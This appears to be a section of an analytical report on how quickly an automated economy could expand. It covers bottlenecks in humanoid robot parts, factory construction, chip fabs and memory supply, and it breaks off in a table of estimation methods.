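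Other counts of humanoid shipments differ a lot. For the first half of 2026, another research firm put worldwide shipments at 19,100 (WAM, *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says*, 2026), while a Chinese industry body counted more than 40,000 from China alone (Tao and Zhang, *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units*, 2026). Part of the difference may come from disagreement over what a humanoid is. The Chinese manufacturer Unitree reportedly objects when its rival AgiBot includes robots on wheels (El Diario Web, *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año*, 2026).

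Counterpoint Research estimates that only 13 per cent of these robots shipped in the first half of 2026 went to manufacturing, and 5 per cent to warehousing and logistics. Installations of industrial robots are growing much more slowly. Factories installed more than 600,000 in 2025, up 11 per cent on 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. At that rate, annual installations would double about every six and a half years.

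### The parts that would run out first

Denain and Rivière looked for the parts that would limit a sudden expansion by dividing the world's current output of each part by the number that one robot needs. They estimate that a humanoid has six planetary reducers, a strong type of reducer used in joints such as the thighs. The world makes about 3 million of these a year, enough for 500,000 humanoids.

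| Part | Humanoids a year that current output could supply | Quadrupeds a year |
|---|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | 500,000 | 750,000 |
| Cycloidal reducers, common in elbows | 500,000 | |
| Strain wave reducers, used in wrists and fingers | 1,000,000 | 1,500,000 |
| Torque sensors | 1,250,000 | 2,500,000 |
| High-resolution encoders | 1,250,000 | 2,500,000 |
| Planetary roller screws | 1,500,000 | |
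| Ball screws | 2,500,000 | |
| Motion controllers | 3,750,000 | 7,500,000 |
| Servo motors | 4,545,000 | 10,000,000 |

Cameras, ordinary bearings, batteries and wiring are made in such large numbers that even a million humanoids a year would hardly add to demand. The limits are lower than the table suggests, because it assumes nobody else uses the parts. Industrial robots also need reducers, and machine tools need ball screws and servo motors. If robot makers bought all the ball screws, their own suppliers would find it harder to get the machine tools they need to expand.

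At the third-quarter 2026 pace of about 64,000 humanoids a year, the robots in this estimate would use about an eighth of the world's planetary reducers. IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) forecasts over 510,000 humanoids a year by 2030, roughly as many as today's reducer plants could supply.

More dexterous hands would lower the limit. Tesla's current design has about 50 actuators (motor units) in each hand, and if other companies did the same, each robot might need three times as many reducers. Existing plants might also be poorly suited to making reducers that small. However, Denain and Rivière point out that warehouse work doesn't require human-like hands, and that better software has allowed robots with simple grippers to do quite precise work.

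A limit of 500,000 humanoids a year only reflects how many reducer plants exist today. How fast the economy can grow depends on how quickly those plants can multiply, and Denain and Rivière are fairly optimistic about this. Reducer plants don't need clean rooms, and they work to tolerances of micrometres rather than the nanometres required in chip plants. Under current expansion plans, output would reach at least twice today's level by 2028 and four times by 2030. If demand surged, Denain and Rivière think output could plausibly grow ten- to thirtyfold by 2030. With a surge at the end of 2027, as in their main scenario, that growth would require reducer output to double every seven to eleven months.

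### New factories and converted ones

Robot makers would also have to wait for new factories. Denain and Rivière estimate that building one takes six to nine months for a fast project in China, ten to twelve months for a more usual one there, and two years or more in most Western countries. They count eight months from groundbreaking to trial production for Tesla's Shanghai plant. That is longer than the 168 days Binder uses, perhaps because the two figures cover different stages of the project.

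The number of factories needed seems manageable. A robot factory makes about 0.09 humanoids per square foot each year, and a car factory makes about 0.1 cars. Producing 10 million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet, or roughly 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. Building them would take about 40,000 construction workers, and running them would take another 40,000 to 120,000 people.

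The study uses wars to measure how much a surge in demand can speed up production. The table shows the factor by which output grew each year before and after demand jumped, and the doubling time that the later rate implies.

| Product | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after | Doubling time after |
|---|---|---|---|
| American fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 times | 2.8 times | 8 months |
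| American tanks, Second World War | 2.57 times | 4.47 times | 6 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 times | 1.91 times | 13 months |
| American synthetic rubber, Second World War | 1.0 times | 4.65 times | 5 months |
| Small piloted drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 times | 1.32 times | 30 months |
| American and European artillery shells, war in Ukraine | 1.0 times | 1.7 times | 16 months |

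In the cases that Denain and Rivière consider most comparable, the yearly growth factor increased by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2. Output of quadruped robots now multiplies by about 2.3 each year. A similar increase would raise that to between 3 and 5, shortening the doubling time from ten months to between five and eight. Output of more mature products, such as robotic arms and drones, would double every 10 to 16 months.

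The study's drone figures are hard to reconcile with its description of production growing from artisan workshops to over 2 million drones a year. The figures may understate how fast production of a simple product can grow when it doesn't require large factories.

Converted factories explain only part of the fast wartime growth. American car plants switched to military vehicles, so tank makers didn't have to build from scratch. But synthetic rubber output grew just as fast with almost no existing industry to convert. Its low starting output made large multiples easier to reach, and even with government money the industry took four years to build. The study doesn't separate the output of converted plants from that of new ones.

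Converting car plants could help humanoid makers a great deal at first. At the densities above, a plant that used to make 300,000 cars a year could assemble about 270,000 humanoids, four times the world's current output, if it could get the parts. But Ford needed eight to ten months to convert its Louisville plant to electric vehicles, about as long as a fast builder in China needs to build a new factory.

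Each plant can also be converted only once, and converting a car plant reduces car production. The United States could double its tank output every six months without doubling its whole economy anywhere near as fast. An automated economy that kept doubling would soon run out of plants to convert and have to build new plants and the machines inside them.

Denain and Rivière suppose that demand surges at the end of 2027, when the world makes about 200,000 humanoids a year. Wartime growth rates would raise annual output to 10 to 30 million by the end of 2030. Allowing for factory construction and the supply of reducers, they consider 1.5 to 3 million clearly achievable and 5 to 10 million plausible. To reach 5 to 10 million, output would have to double every six to eight months, more than ten times the 16-day doubling time of Binder's solar power system.

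### Estimates for machines that build machines

Robots could shorten these times by doing the construction and factory work. The American company Agility Robotics plans to employ 500 people at its humanoid robot factory, RoboFab. Denain and Rivière expect the factory to make about 6,000 robots a year at full capacity. If one robot replaced each worker, RoboFab could make the staff for a second factory in a month. But the second factory would also need a building, machines and parts, and the companies that make those would need robots too.

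Three estimates try to take more of this into account, and they range from a few weeks to a few years. The economist Robin Hanson gives one of the shortest in *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*. He writes that factories can usually double their capital in a few weeks to a few months, and that the economy could double every month or so if machines replaced almost all workers. He uses a standard growth model in which output is proportional to capital, but doesn't say where his figure for factories comes from.

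Hanson also extrapolates from history. He estimates that the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years under foraging, every thousand years under farming, and every fifteen years under industry. If the next change were of similar size, the economy would double every month or faster. This pattern is based on very few transitions, and we can't infer from it what a machine-tool factory can do.

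Hanson's one-month doubling time for factories is close to machinery makers' own payback times in the 2017 tables, but the same calculation gives a doubling time of about seven months for the whole economy. Monthly doubling may therefore be plausible for one kind of factory with well-stocked suppliers, but much too fast for the economy as a whole.

Davidson and Hadshar are more cautious and explain their calculations in *The Industrial Explosion* (Forethought, 2025), which they describe as a rough research note. They assume today's physical technology and plentiful AI to control it, and use two methods to estimate how long the number of robots would initially take to double.

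The first method divides the value of factories' physical capital by the value they add each year. In 2022, American manufacturers had $5.4 trillion of physical capital and added $2.6 trillion of value (the note misprints both figures as billions), so they needed about two years to add as much value as their capital was worth. Davidson and Hadshar think AI management could shorten this by a factor of two to four, and they settle on an estimate of a year or less.

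This method counts a dollar's worth of soft drinks the same as a dollar's worth of lathes. It also leaves out the mines and power stations that supply the factories and would have to grow with them. But new factories would start producing before the two years ended. With continuous reinvestment, the same figures give a doubling time of about 17 months, even without better management.

The second method is to estimate how long a humanoid robot would take to earn back its cost. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night, and as well as the most productive people, might do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year. If it cost $100,000 to make, it would pay for itself in five months.

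But a robot's price today includes only a small part of the cost of the factory that made it, because the owner expects to use the factory for ten years or so. If the number of robots doubled in one year, new factories would have to pay for themselves about ten times as fast. Rushed construction would also cost more. Davidson and Hadshar therefore lengthen the estimate to one or two years, then shorten it to about a year because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose salaries are part of the robot's price.

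They put less weight on this second method. Another weakness is that it values the robot's work at a human wage, which would fall as robots became plentiful. A robot that earns back its price quickly while robots are scarce may still take a long time to help make another robot. The note's main text puts the first doubling at about a year, but its appendix puts it at "a few years", so the estimate is quite loose.

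Davidson and Hadshar expect the number of robots to double faster over time, because manufacturers learn as they produce more. Based on cost records from other industries, they estimate that the number would double one to five times before the growth rate doubled. If the growth rate doubled after every three doublings in the number of robots, as in the American economy as a whole, the doubling time would fall from one year to 16 days after about 14 doublings. The number of robots would then have grown more than ten-thousandfold in only four to six years.

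It is unclear whether learning would continue for that long. Cost records include savings on labour, which can't be repeated once robots do all the work. Davidson and Hadshar also warn that some other kind of capital might improve more slowly and hold the robots back.

Feynman instead proposes to make the machines smaller. His hypothetical device, the Autofac, is a metal box one metre on each side that weighs about 50 kilograms and holds robot arms and miniature machine tools. He estimates that it could make a copy of itself in five weeks. He starts with an ordinary machine shop, divides the cost of its machines (less the steel) by the cost of labour, and finds that a machinist would need about a year to build another shop. He then makes three adjustments:

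- The machines are one-fifth of normal size, so each cut is a fifth as long and takes a fifth of the time at the same cutting speed.
- They never rest, which makes them four times as fast.
- The robot arms are clumsier than a machinist, which doubles the time.

Multiplying a year by one-fifth, one-quarter and two gives a tenth of a year, or about five weeks. At that rate, one box would become about a thousand after a year of copying. The boxes could also build larger versions of themselves when somebody needed full-sized machines.

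The Autofac would make its own bearings, motors and cutting tools but would need steel and electronics from outside suppliers, so the five weeks don't include the time to expand steelworks or chip plants. Feynman also admits that ovens and electric motors don't shrink as well as other machines.

One reader of the post objected that a company had spent more than ten years trying to fully automate its machining. Its machines often ran unattended for six hours or longer, but people still had to deal with various problems. This objection is less relevant to a fully automated economy, where AI is assumed to be able to handle such problems. Another reader's objection still applies, which is that manufacturers use carbide cutting tools, plastics and special alloys because they save money, and a machine made almost entirely of ordinary steel would be less efficient. If Feynman's simpler machines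 cut more slowly than those in the machine shop he started from, the five-week estimate would be too short.

In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle find that the time a machine takes to copy itself tends to rise with the fourth root of its mass. They conclude that machines a metre across or larger might take months or years unless they used nanoscale manufacturing. NASA's early-1980s design for a self-copying factory on the Moon weighed 100 tonnes and would have taken a year. Scaled down from that design by the fourth-root rule, a 50-kilogram machine would take about eight weeks, not far from Feynman's estimate. But the rule is very loose, since another design with about four times the mass of NASA's would have taken 54 years. Both designs exist only on paper, so the agreement with Feynman's estimate is weak evidence that anyone could build an Autofac.

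### How much slow machinery would hold back growth

Binder's energy calculation can show how much these differences matter. His main design has an energy payback time of 10.4 days, and its factories add 154 square days, not counting the machinery that those factories need. Suppose that all this machinery has an own payback time of *p* days. The growth rate g, measured per day, then satisfies

(1 − 10.4g)(1 − pg) = 154g²

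Setting *p* to zero gives Binder's original result. The table shows what happens with slower machinery. The calculation is simple arithmetic that ignores lags, and the values of *p* are only examples.

| Own payback time of machinery (days) | Doubling time of the economy (days) | Doubling time if energy were free (days) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13 | |
| 29 | 24 | 20 |
| 90 | 64 | 62 |
| 365 | 253 | 253 |

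If machinery had a payback time of 29 days, the figure for machine tools in the 2017 tables, it would nearly double the economy's doubling time. If it took 90 days, machinery would determine the doubling time almost alone, and even free energy would shorten it by only two days. Machinery's own payback time would have to be about 11 days for the economy to double in 16 days, but 39 days would be enough for it to double in a month.

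Twenty-nine days is probably too short for machinery as a whole, because the motors, bearings and machine tools in this group are also needed to make one another. With free energy, the 2017 economy would take about five and a half months to double, which corresponds to a payback time of about 240 days for everything except energy. Cutting that to 11 days would take a more than twentyfold improvement. If the machinery doubled every five weeks like the Autofac, the whole economy would double in five to six weeks.

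Binder sped up the energy system mostly by using much less material. Machine tools can't be lightened as much because a light frame bends and vibrates, which makes the cuts less accurate. In an earlier part of the series, Binder thought that building less durable equipment could save the economy capital, and that 10 per cent was probably a conservative figure, but he wasn't sure that much larger savings were realistic. Smaller machines, as in Feynman's proposal, might save more.

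Construction delays would matter at least as much. If machinery had a payback time of 29 days but all capital took six months to build, with an average lag of three months, the economy would double in about 65 days instead of 24.

### Trucks that never stop

An economy that only builds more of itself has little use for family cars, but it needs trucks, cranes and diggers to move materials and put up equipment. These vehicles contain many of the same motors, gears and bearings as robots, so vehicle makers and robot makers would compete for parts.

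Binder's energy estimate already includes the trucks that make the final deliveries. He assumes that they would break even after 38 days, compared with 732 days for the American trucking industry in 2017. This is the largest difference from today's industry in any of his comparisons.

Much of the gap comes from how many hours the trucks run. Binder's fleet drives day and night, whereas today's trucks stand idle while their drivers sleep, and his round-the-clock adjustment covers factories but not trucking. If the average truck now runs 40 hours a week, running it for all 168 would shorten the 732 days to about 174, which is still more than four times Binder's figure. The trucking industry includes many kinds of business, so its average may be a poor guide to a fleet designed for one job. Binder's trucks can also be lighter because they only have to last a year.

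The gap matters less than its size suggests because deliveries use little energy, accounting for only 0.18 of the 10.4 days in the energy payback time. If the fleet took the full 732 days to break even, the solar power system would double in about 16 days instead of 13, before counting construction delays. Loading and unloading would probably keep even driverless trucks from running all the time, so the doubling time is likely to fall between those two figures.

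For the machines that install the solar equipment, however, Binder assumes a longer time to break even than in the most similar industry today, 242 days compared with 68. Construction companies now use fairly little equipment because people do much of the work, and an automated economy would have to replace those people with robots.

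## Could chip production keep up?

A robot needs small chips to control its motors. In Binder's model, it also needs a share of a data centre, where much larger chips run the AI that operates the robot. Chips weigh almost nothing and contain little scarce material, so they barely affect the estimates for energy and mining. The difficulty is that an advanced chip takes about three months to make, in a plant that takes years to build and equip.

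### From quartz to finished chips

Chipmaking starts with very pure silicon. Furnaces reduce quartz to crude silicon, and chemical plants turn this into a gas, distil it, and deposit it as solid silicon with less than about one foreign atom in a billion. Another machine melts the solid and pulls out a single crystal. A two-metre crystal takes roughly two days to grow, because pulling it faster would spoil it. Wafer makers then saw the crystal into thin discs called wafers, usually 300 millimetres across, and polish them.

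Chips need very little silicon. SEMI, the trade association for chip plants' suppliers, forecast in June 2025 that the world would be able to process 11.1 million 300-millimetre wafers a month in 2028. A wafer weighs about 128 grams, so a year's worth would contain about 17,000 tonnes of silicon, half the weight of the iodine that miners now produce in a year. The solar industry already purifies many times as much silicon, though to a lower standard. The five companies that make most of the blank wafers would need more crystal pullers and polishing machines to expand, but neither seems especially hard to build.

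A plant called a fab turns the blank wafers into chips. A lithography machine, or scanner, projects a pattern onto the wafer, and other machines etch away material, deposit new layers or implant atoms that change how the silicon conducts. The fab repeats this with new patterns, building up the whole circuit over hundreds of steps.

The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of EUV scanners (IBTimes Australia, *ASML Says Customers Express Interest in Orders for 2029 and 2030*, 2026). Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026) puts its output of standard EUV scanners at 44 in 2025 and about 65 in 2026. The quarterly sales reported there imply a price of about €240 million each. ASML plans to add 30 per cent to its capacity in 2027 and is considering another 30 per cent in 2028 (ASML,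 2026). That would mean about 85 scanners and then 110, so output would double in a little over two years.

Chipmakers want more scanners than that. An analyst quoted in *ASML posts results; Intel Puts High NA EUV Into Production* (Lapedus, 2026) expects TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced processors, to get 38 EUV scanners in 2027 when it could use about 45. Memory makers compete for the same machines and provided 46 per cent of ASML's equipment revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

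Faster scanners can make up part of the shortfall. ASML's next EUV model will expose up to 260 wafers an hour, compared with 230 for the current one. If a chip needed 20 EUV exposures, a scanner that never stopped could finish about 9,400 wafers a month instead of 8,300, in the same floor space. Chipmakers can also upgrade the scanners they already own, which adds capacity sooner than buying new ones.

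SEMI's *300mm Fab Outlook* (2026) tracks over 400 fabs and production lines for 300-millimetre wafers. A new fab usually takes two years or more to build, and then more time to reach full output. *Memory Makers Only Expect To Meet 60% Of Demand By End 2027* (Chee, 2026) cites a Nikkei Asia report that Samsung would complete its fourth fab at Pyeongtaek, South Korea, in 2026 but begin mass production there only in "2027 or later".

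Finished wafers go to packaging plants, which cut them into chips, test the chips and add the electrical connections to the rest of the computer. An AI processor shares its package with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supply data fast enough to keep up with the processor. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, dominate the memory market. According to Tom's Hardware's *SK Group chairman says memory chip shortage will last until 2030* (2026), SK Hynix has about 57 per cent of the HBM market. SK Hynix planned to start building a $13 billion plant to package and test HBM in April 2026 and to finish it about 20 months later, by the end of 2027.

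### Which of the delays are physical?

These delays have different causes, so automation would shorten some far more than others.

| Delay | Length today | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Wafer cycle (time a wafer spends in the fab) | About 90 days for advanced chips | Partly physical, partly queues between machines |
| Building a fab | Two years or more | Physical work, plus permits |
| Building a packaging plant | About 20 months | Physical work |
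| Tool delivery | ASML is taking orders for 2028 | Mostly backlog |
| Climb to good yields | Months to more than a year | Learning |

Binder takes the 90-day wafer cycle from figures for TSMC and Intel. If a wafer goes through 700 steps in that time, each step takes about three hours on average, and the wafer spends much of that time waiting. Fabs accept these queues to keep their €240 million scanners constantly busy. In an economy that doubles every few weeks, keeping unfinished wafers waiting would cost much more, so a fab might do better with more machines and shorter queues. Binder assumes automation would cut most production cycles to a third of their current length, which would shorten the wafer cycle to 30 days.

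The backlog of scanner orders is a queue like the one for transformers, so it shouldn't count as a lag. ASML set its current capacity before it knew how much demand would grow. By October 2026, it expected demand to exceed even its expanded output for 2027 and 2028, and it was looking for ways to increase output further. The backlog still limits growth over the next few years, because a new fab can't make advanced chips without scanners.

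Yield is the share of chips on a wafer that work. A new fab often starts with a low yield, and raising it from 40 to 80 per cent would double output without new machines. To raise yield, engineers have to find a fault, change a step and see whether the next wafers come out better. With a 90-day cycle, they can see the final result of only about four successive changes a year, although they can test some steps separately much sooner.

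Binder lists this climb among the physical limits that automation can't remove. That seems right for a new generation of chips, since even a perfect engineer would have to wait for wafers, but less right for an economy that builds the same fab again and again. Chipmakers already copy proven fabs in close detail to avoid solving the same problems twice, and the fiftieth copy should need much less learning than the first.

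### What the delays would do to growth

The lag formula roughly estimates how much these delays could slow growth. Without a lag, computing's own ten-day payback time would allow a growth rate of about 36 per year.

| Lag | Growth rate (per year) | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36 | 7 days |
| 30 days | 12.7 | 20 days |
| 90 days | 6.8 | 37 days |
| 2 years | 1.6 | 5.3 months |

Today's wafer cycle alone would therefore keep computing from doubling every two weeks, and even the 30-day cycle would allow a doubling only every 20 days.

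These figures are illustrative, because the 36 covers data centres, not fabs. It includes the computing used to design and assemble a server but leaves out the scanners that fabs need to make chips for new scanners. That loop could be slower. By contrast, the last row makes growth look too slow, because it treats all the capital as if it waited two years. If spending were spread evenly over a two-year build, the doubling time would be 3.9 months. It would be even shorter if most of the money went on tools that arrived near the end, as it does in a modern fab.

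The effect on the whole economy also depends on how much of its capital is chips and fabs. The table applies the same rough calculation used for mines and buildings, which assumes that only one kind of capital has a delay and that the economy would otherwise double every 16 days. The shares of capital are guesses, and the average lag for fabs is again half their construction time.

| What is delayed | Share of the cost of new capital | Delay | Doubling time |
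|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 2% | 30-day wafer cycle | 17 days |
| Chips | 2% | 90-day wafer cycle | 22 days |
| Fabs and their tools | 1% | 6 months to build | 20 days |
| Fabs and their tools | 1% | 2 years to build | 48 days |

The wafer cycle is therefore a smaller problem for the whole economy than for data centres alone. Fab construction is a bigger problem. At today's building speeds, fabs would triple the economy's doubling time even if they made up only 1% of new capital, because the economy would have to commit materials to them so many doublings in advance.

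### How many chips would the economy need?

Binder estimates that one server could replace 130 workers, or about 16 for each of its eight Nvidia H100 chips. Because people work only about 2,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year, a server running around the clock needs about 0.23 × 10¹⁵ operations per second to replace each worker, less than a quarter of the rate he assumes for a brain. The estimate uses the server's peak rating of about 30 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, and real programs usually reach only part of that.

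The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that the AI chips installed worldwide by January 2026 had the computing power of more than 15 million H100s and drew over 10 gigawatts. By Binder's figures, these chips could replace about 240 million workers. Replacing all of the world's roughly 3.5 billion workers would take 14 times as many.

But if the 10,000-fold uncertainty about the brain extends equally far above and below the central figure, the same 15 million chips could replace anywhere from 2.4 million to 24 billion workers. *The AI Industrial Explosion* treats 10¹⁵ as a loose upper limit on the computation that should physically be needed to do a worker's job, because Binder expects specialised programs to do many tasks with less computation than a brain uses, as some already do. However, nobody has yet built an AI system that can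 do everything a worker does, so how much computation one would actually need is unknown.

The number of chips a robot needs depends on how much computing a brain's work takes, which is uncertain. In the central case, a humanoid that works day and night needs about a quarter of an H100. With its share of the data centre, this computing adds about $14,000 to the cost of a $30,000 body. Ten million humanoids, the most that Denain and Rivière consider plausible for 2030, would need fewer than 3 million chips. If a brain's work took a hundred times as much computing, each robot would need about 27 chips costing $1.4 million, and ten million robots would need 18 times the world's stock of chips at the start of 2026.

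That is well beyond Binder's case in which robots and computing cost ten times as much and the economy still doubles in a year and a half. In the central case, data centres make up only 0.5 per cent of output in the fastest-growing mix. All electronics make up 6.4 per cent, compared with 1.1 per cent today, so most of the extra demand comes from equipment other than data centres. Chips would be a minor cost if the central estimate is right, but could be one of the largest if the true figure is a hundred times higher.

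### Why computing power grows faster than chip plants

In Epoch AI's *Data Insights* for October 2026, Juniewicz and You estimate that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. It grew roughly sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI also estimates that the total stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025. If the stock kept tripling every year, it would reach the level needed for 3.5 billion workers about two and a half years after January 2026.

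Fab capacity is growing far more slowly.

| Measure | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power of AI chips sold | 150% | 9 months |
| Output of EUV scanners, 2025 to 2028, if ASML carries out both expansions | 36% | 2.3 years |
| Capacity for advanced chips (7 nanometres and below), 2024 to 2028 | 14% | 5 years |
| Capacity for all 300-millimetre wafers, 2024 to 2028 | 7% | 10 years |

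SEMI made its wafer forecasts before chipmakers and ASML raised their plans, so the last two rows may be too low. Even so, most of the growth in computing power must have come from something other than new fabs. If advanced capacity grew by 14 per cent a year, the computing power the AI industry gets from each unit of that capacity must have grown about 2.2-fold.

Some of the growth in AI computing power comes from better chips. Newer processors do more calculations on the same area of silicon, partly because designers have switched to less precise numbers that take fewer transistors to multiply. The rest comes from making AI chips on wafers that would otherwise have gone into phones and other products. This diversion has to stop once AI uses nearly all the advanced wafers. If AI chips started with a tenth of them and that share doubled every year, they would reach this limit in a little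 over three years.

Chip designs could keep improving for longer, particularly if AI does the designing. But a self-copying economy needs its fabs to make more chips, because a robot's motor controller with smaller transistors still can't do the work of two. Once the diversion is over, the number of chips can grow only as fast as fabs multiply or fit more chips on a wafer.

Companies, however, build only as many fabs as they expect to fill, and until recently few expected demand like this, so the slow growth of wafer capacity doesn't show how fast fabs could multiply. SEMI forecasts that spending on equipment for 300-millimetre fabs will exceed $150 billion in 2027, then grow by only 3 per cent in 2028 and 11 per cent in 2029. An automated economy that reinvested everything would increase this spending much faster.

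### The memory shortage

Demand for memory chips already exceeds what fabs can make. Chey Tae-won, chairman of SK Group, which controls SK Hynix, said in March 2026 that the industry's supply of wafers was more than 20 per cent short of demand. He expected the shortage to last until about 2030, because adding wafers takes at least four to five years. He seems to have meant the capacity to process wafers, since blank wafers are much easier to make.

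Later forecasts differ on when the shortage will end. Samsung expects it to be worse in 2027 than in 2026 and to last through 2028 (Chen, *Samsung*, 2026). SK Hynix expects the shortage to peak in 2027 and continue through 2030 (TechSpot, *SK Hynix predicts memory crunch will peak in 2027*, 2026). It repeated the 2030 warning with its quarterly results in October (Ganglani, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*, 2026). Chee cites a researcher at Counterpoint who expects supply and demand to return to normal in 2028.

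Memory makers benefit when customers believe that supplies will stay short, so their forecasts deserve some suspicion. SK Hynix made an operating profit of 83 trillion won on revenue of 105 trillion that quarter. *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand* (Wang, 2026) reports the opposite worry, that record spending on data centres could eventually lead to oversupply. Investors seem to take this seriously, as SK Hynix's shares had lost about half their value since mid-year.

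Estimates of the size of the gap are also inconsistent. Chee reports that memory makers expect to meet about 60 per cent of demand by the end of 2027, and that closing the gap would take production growth of 12 per cent, compared with the 7.5 per cent that Counterpoint finds in current plans. Even if both are yearly rates, two years of growth at the higher rate would raise output only about 9 per cent above the lower rate, too little to close a 40 per cent shortfall. Maruccia, in *Chipmakers on track to meet only 60% of AI memory demand*, applies the 60 per cent only to HBM, the kind of memory that AI processors use, which would explain the mismatch. If so, the shortfall for all memory is much smaller than the shortfall for HBM.

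Memory shortages last partly because manufacturers fear a glut. Chips from a fab ordered today will go on sale in a few years, when prices may have collapsed, so memory makers expand cautiously. Long contracts reduce that risk. Samsung is moving 60 to 70 per cent of its capacity into binding multi-year agreements, and SK Hynix has done the same with more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. SK Hynix also plans to spend at least 40 trillion won on new capacity in 2026, a third more than the year before.

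Wang (2026) reports in *Samsung, SK Hynix say memory crunch could drag on for years* that increasingly complex manufacturing also limits how quickly new capacity can start up. An automated economy would face the same limit, but it would not share chipmakers' caution about expanding, since its fabs would have a customer for every chip. The four to five years that Chey mentions are therefore a better guide to the first years of a transition, when builders would still depend on today's suppliers and compete with everyone else for memory, than to how long an automated economy would need.

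### Could older chips do most of the work?

Most machines don't need advanced chips. Motor controllers, power switches and sensors work well with circuits from much older generations, which fabs can print without EUV light. Chipmakers label each generation in nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer generations. According to SEMI, only about a tenth of the world's 300-millimetre wafer capacity in 2024 was for 7 nanometres or below. The rest includes memory as well as older processors and control chips.

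Older chips also have fewer layers, so they spend less time in the fab. They don't have to wait for EUV scanners, but they still need other scanners, and ASML plans to make only about 130 of its most advanced non-EUV type in 2026. Binder's solar design already uses simple silicon chips as power switches. If the plants that make them took 235 days to break even, as the American semiconductor industry did in 2017, instead of 151, the solar power system's 13-day doubling time would rise by only about six hours.

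In Binder's model, the AI that controls robots runs in data centres, so the robots could use mostly simple chips. The data centres would then be the main users of advanced chips. They could also use older chips, but these are slower and use more energy. Nvidia's V100, launched in 2017, was made with a 12-nanometre process that doesn't use EUV. By Nvidia's specifications, it does about an eighth as many calculations per second as an H100 of the same size, at the same precision, and uses about 3.4 times as much energy per calculation. Some of that difference comes from the H100's better design, so a new chip made with the old process would probably do better than the V100.

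Eight times as many chips is still within Binder's tenfold case, so an economy that had to run all its AI on 12-nanometre chips could double in about a year and a half on his central estimate of what a brain requires. Losing EUV altogether would slow an economy with 2017 methods but wouldn't stop it. An economy that aimed to double every two weeks would need eight times as many wafers to make these chips, and fabs for older chips also take a long time to build.

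Converting an old fab is faster than building a new one. Lapedus's analyst notes that TSMC is converting some of its 28-nanometre capacity in Taiwan to 3 nanometres. As with car plants that switch to robots, each fab can make this change only once, and every conversion reduces the supply of simple chips. In 2021, carmakers stopped assembly lines because they lacked simple chips that cost a few dollars each.

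## Why are long supply chains harder to estimate than energy?

Binder could estimate how fast a solar power system might double because he needed to count only energy. Making plastic, making steel and building a smelter all take energy, so he could add up the whole system in joules and compare the total with what the panels deliver. Engineers had already published the energy needed to make most of the materials, thermodynamics sets a minimum for each, and there were only 36 processes to count.

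Machinery, unlike energy, has no common unit. An hour on a gear grinder can't replace an hour in a hardening furnace, so an engineer who knew only that a robot takes 500 hours of machine time couldn't work out how many robots a country could build. The engineer would also need to know how many hours each kind of machine spends on the robot, and how many it spends on each of the other machines. Binder's energy estimate used only one row and one column of the matrix T, which lists what each sector needs from every other to expand. For a thousand kinds of machine, T has a million entries, and although most would be zero, someone would have to find out which.

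Errors also matter more in estimates of supply chains than of energy. Even a large error in the estimate for Binder's panels would lengthen the energy payback time only a little, because panels are one item in a long sum. But a robot without bearings doesn't work, however many motors are available. Suppose a robot depends on 1,000 kinds of parts, and each has a 1 per cent chance of being far slower to make than engineers expect. About ten will be slow, and any one of them could hold up robot production until somebody finds a substitute.

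### What a list of materials leaves out

The energy needed to make a steel gear depends mostly on its mass, but the time depends more on how precise the gear has to be, which can't be worked out from its weight. Needlessly tight tolerances slow production, require extra operations and costlier tools, and lead inspectors to reject more parts, according to *LMF Parts Fabrication Sector*, an appendix to NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982).

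Measuring a machine's output by mass can even give absurd answers. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* estimates that a chip-making machine weighing several tons would take 24 days to produce its own mass of chips, at one chip a minute. That estimate holds only if each chip weighs several ounces. If a chip weighs one gram, a three-tonne machine would need nearly six years. But the machine contains only a few ounces of chips, which it could make in an hour or two. None of these figures includes the time it takes to make the machine's lenses.

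Long chains also take time because the steps have to happen in order. Materials for the solar field pass through two or three transport links between the mine and the finished field. Suppose the steel in a robot's gears passes through ten, and each adds three days, so the ore must be committed 30 days ahead. An economy that doubles every 16 days grows 3.7-fold in that time, so the ore takes up 3.7 times as large a share of the economy as it would without the delay. For two or three links, the factor is only 1.3 to 1.5. Engineers may also need several attempts to get a new process right, as chipmakers do when they raise yields, and a parts list doesn't show how long that takes.

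Some plants work only above a certain size. NASA's team needed an acid plant to extract metals from lunar soil, and an adviser told them that the smallest practical one would weigh about 1,000 kilograms. Their design used two, at 1,250 kilograms each, so they could not have shrunk the factory much further without redesigning it. An economy with thousands of acid plants can ignore this minimum size because it can add plants one at a time. The minimum matters more early on, or for a plant so large that the world needs only a few.

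Another engineer might also do the same job in a different way. According to the NASA appendix, perhaps 300 distinct manufacturing techniques were in wide use around 1980, and the team thought four of them (plaster casting, vapour deposition, extrusion and laser machining) could make most of their factory's parts. A complete estimate for one robot design can therefore show that robots could double at least that fast, but it can't rule out a faster design. The thermodynamic minimum energy for making a material applies to every process, but nobody has found a comparable minimum for the time it takes to build a robot.

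### Four ways to estimate anyway

Researchers have tried four methods, and each has a different blind spot.

| Method | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Input-output tables | What the whole economy buys, including things no engineer would think to list | A scarce tool inside a large industry |
| Step-by-step plant designs | Which step takes the most material, energy or time | Any plant or part that the designer forgot |
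| Past surges in production | A speed that real factories have reached | How much of the growth relied on plants, parts and workers taken from elsewhere |
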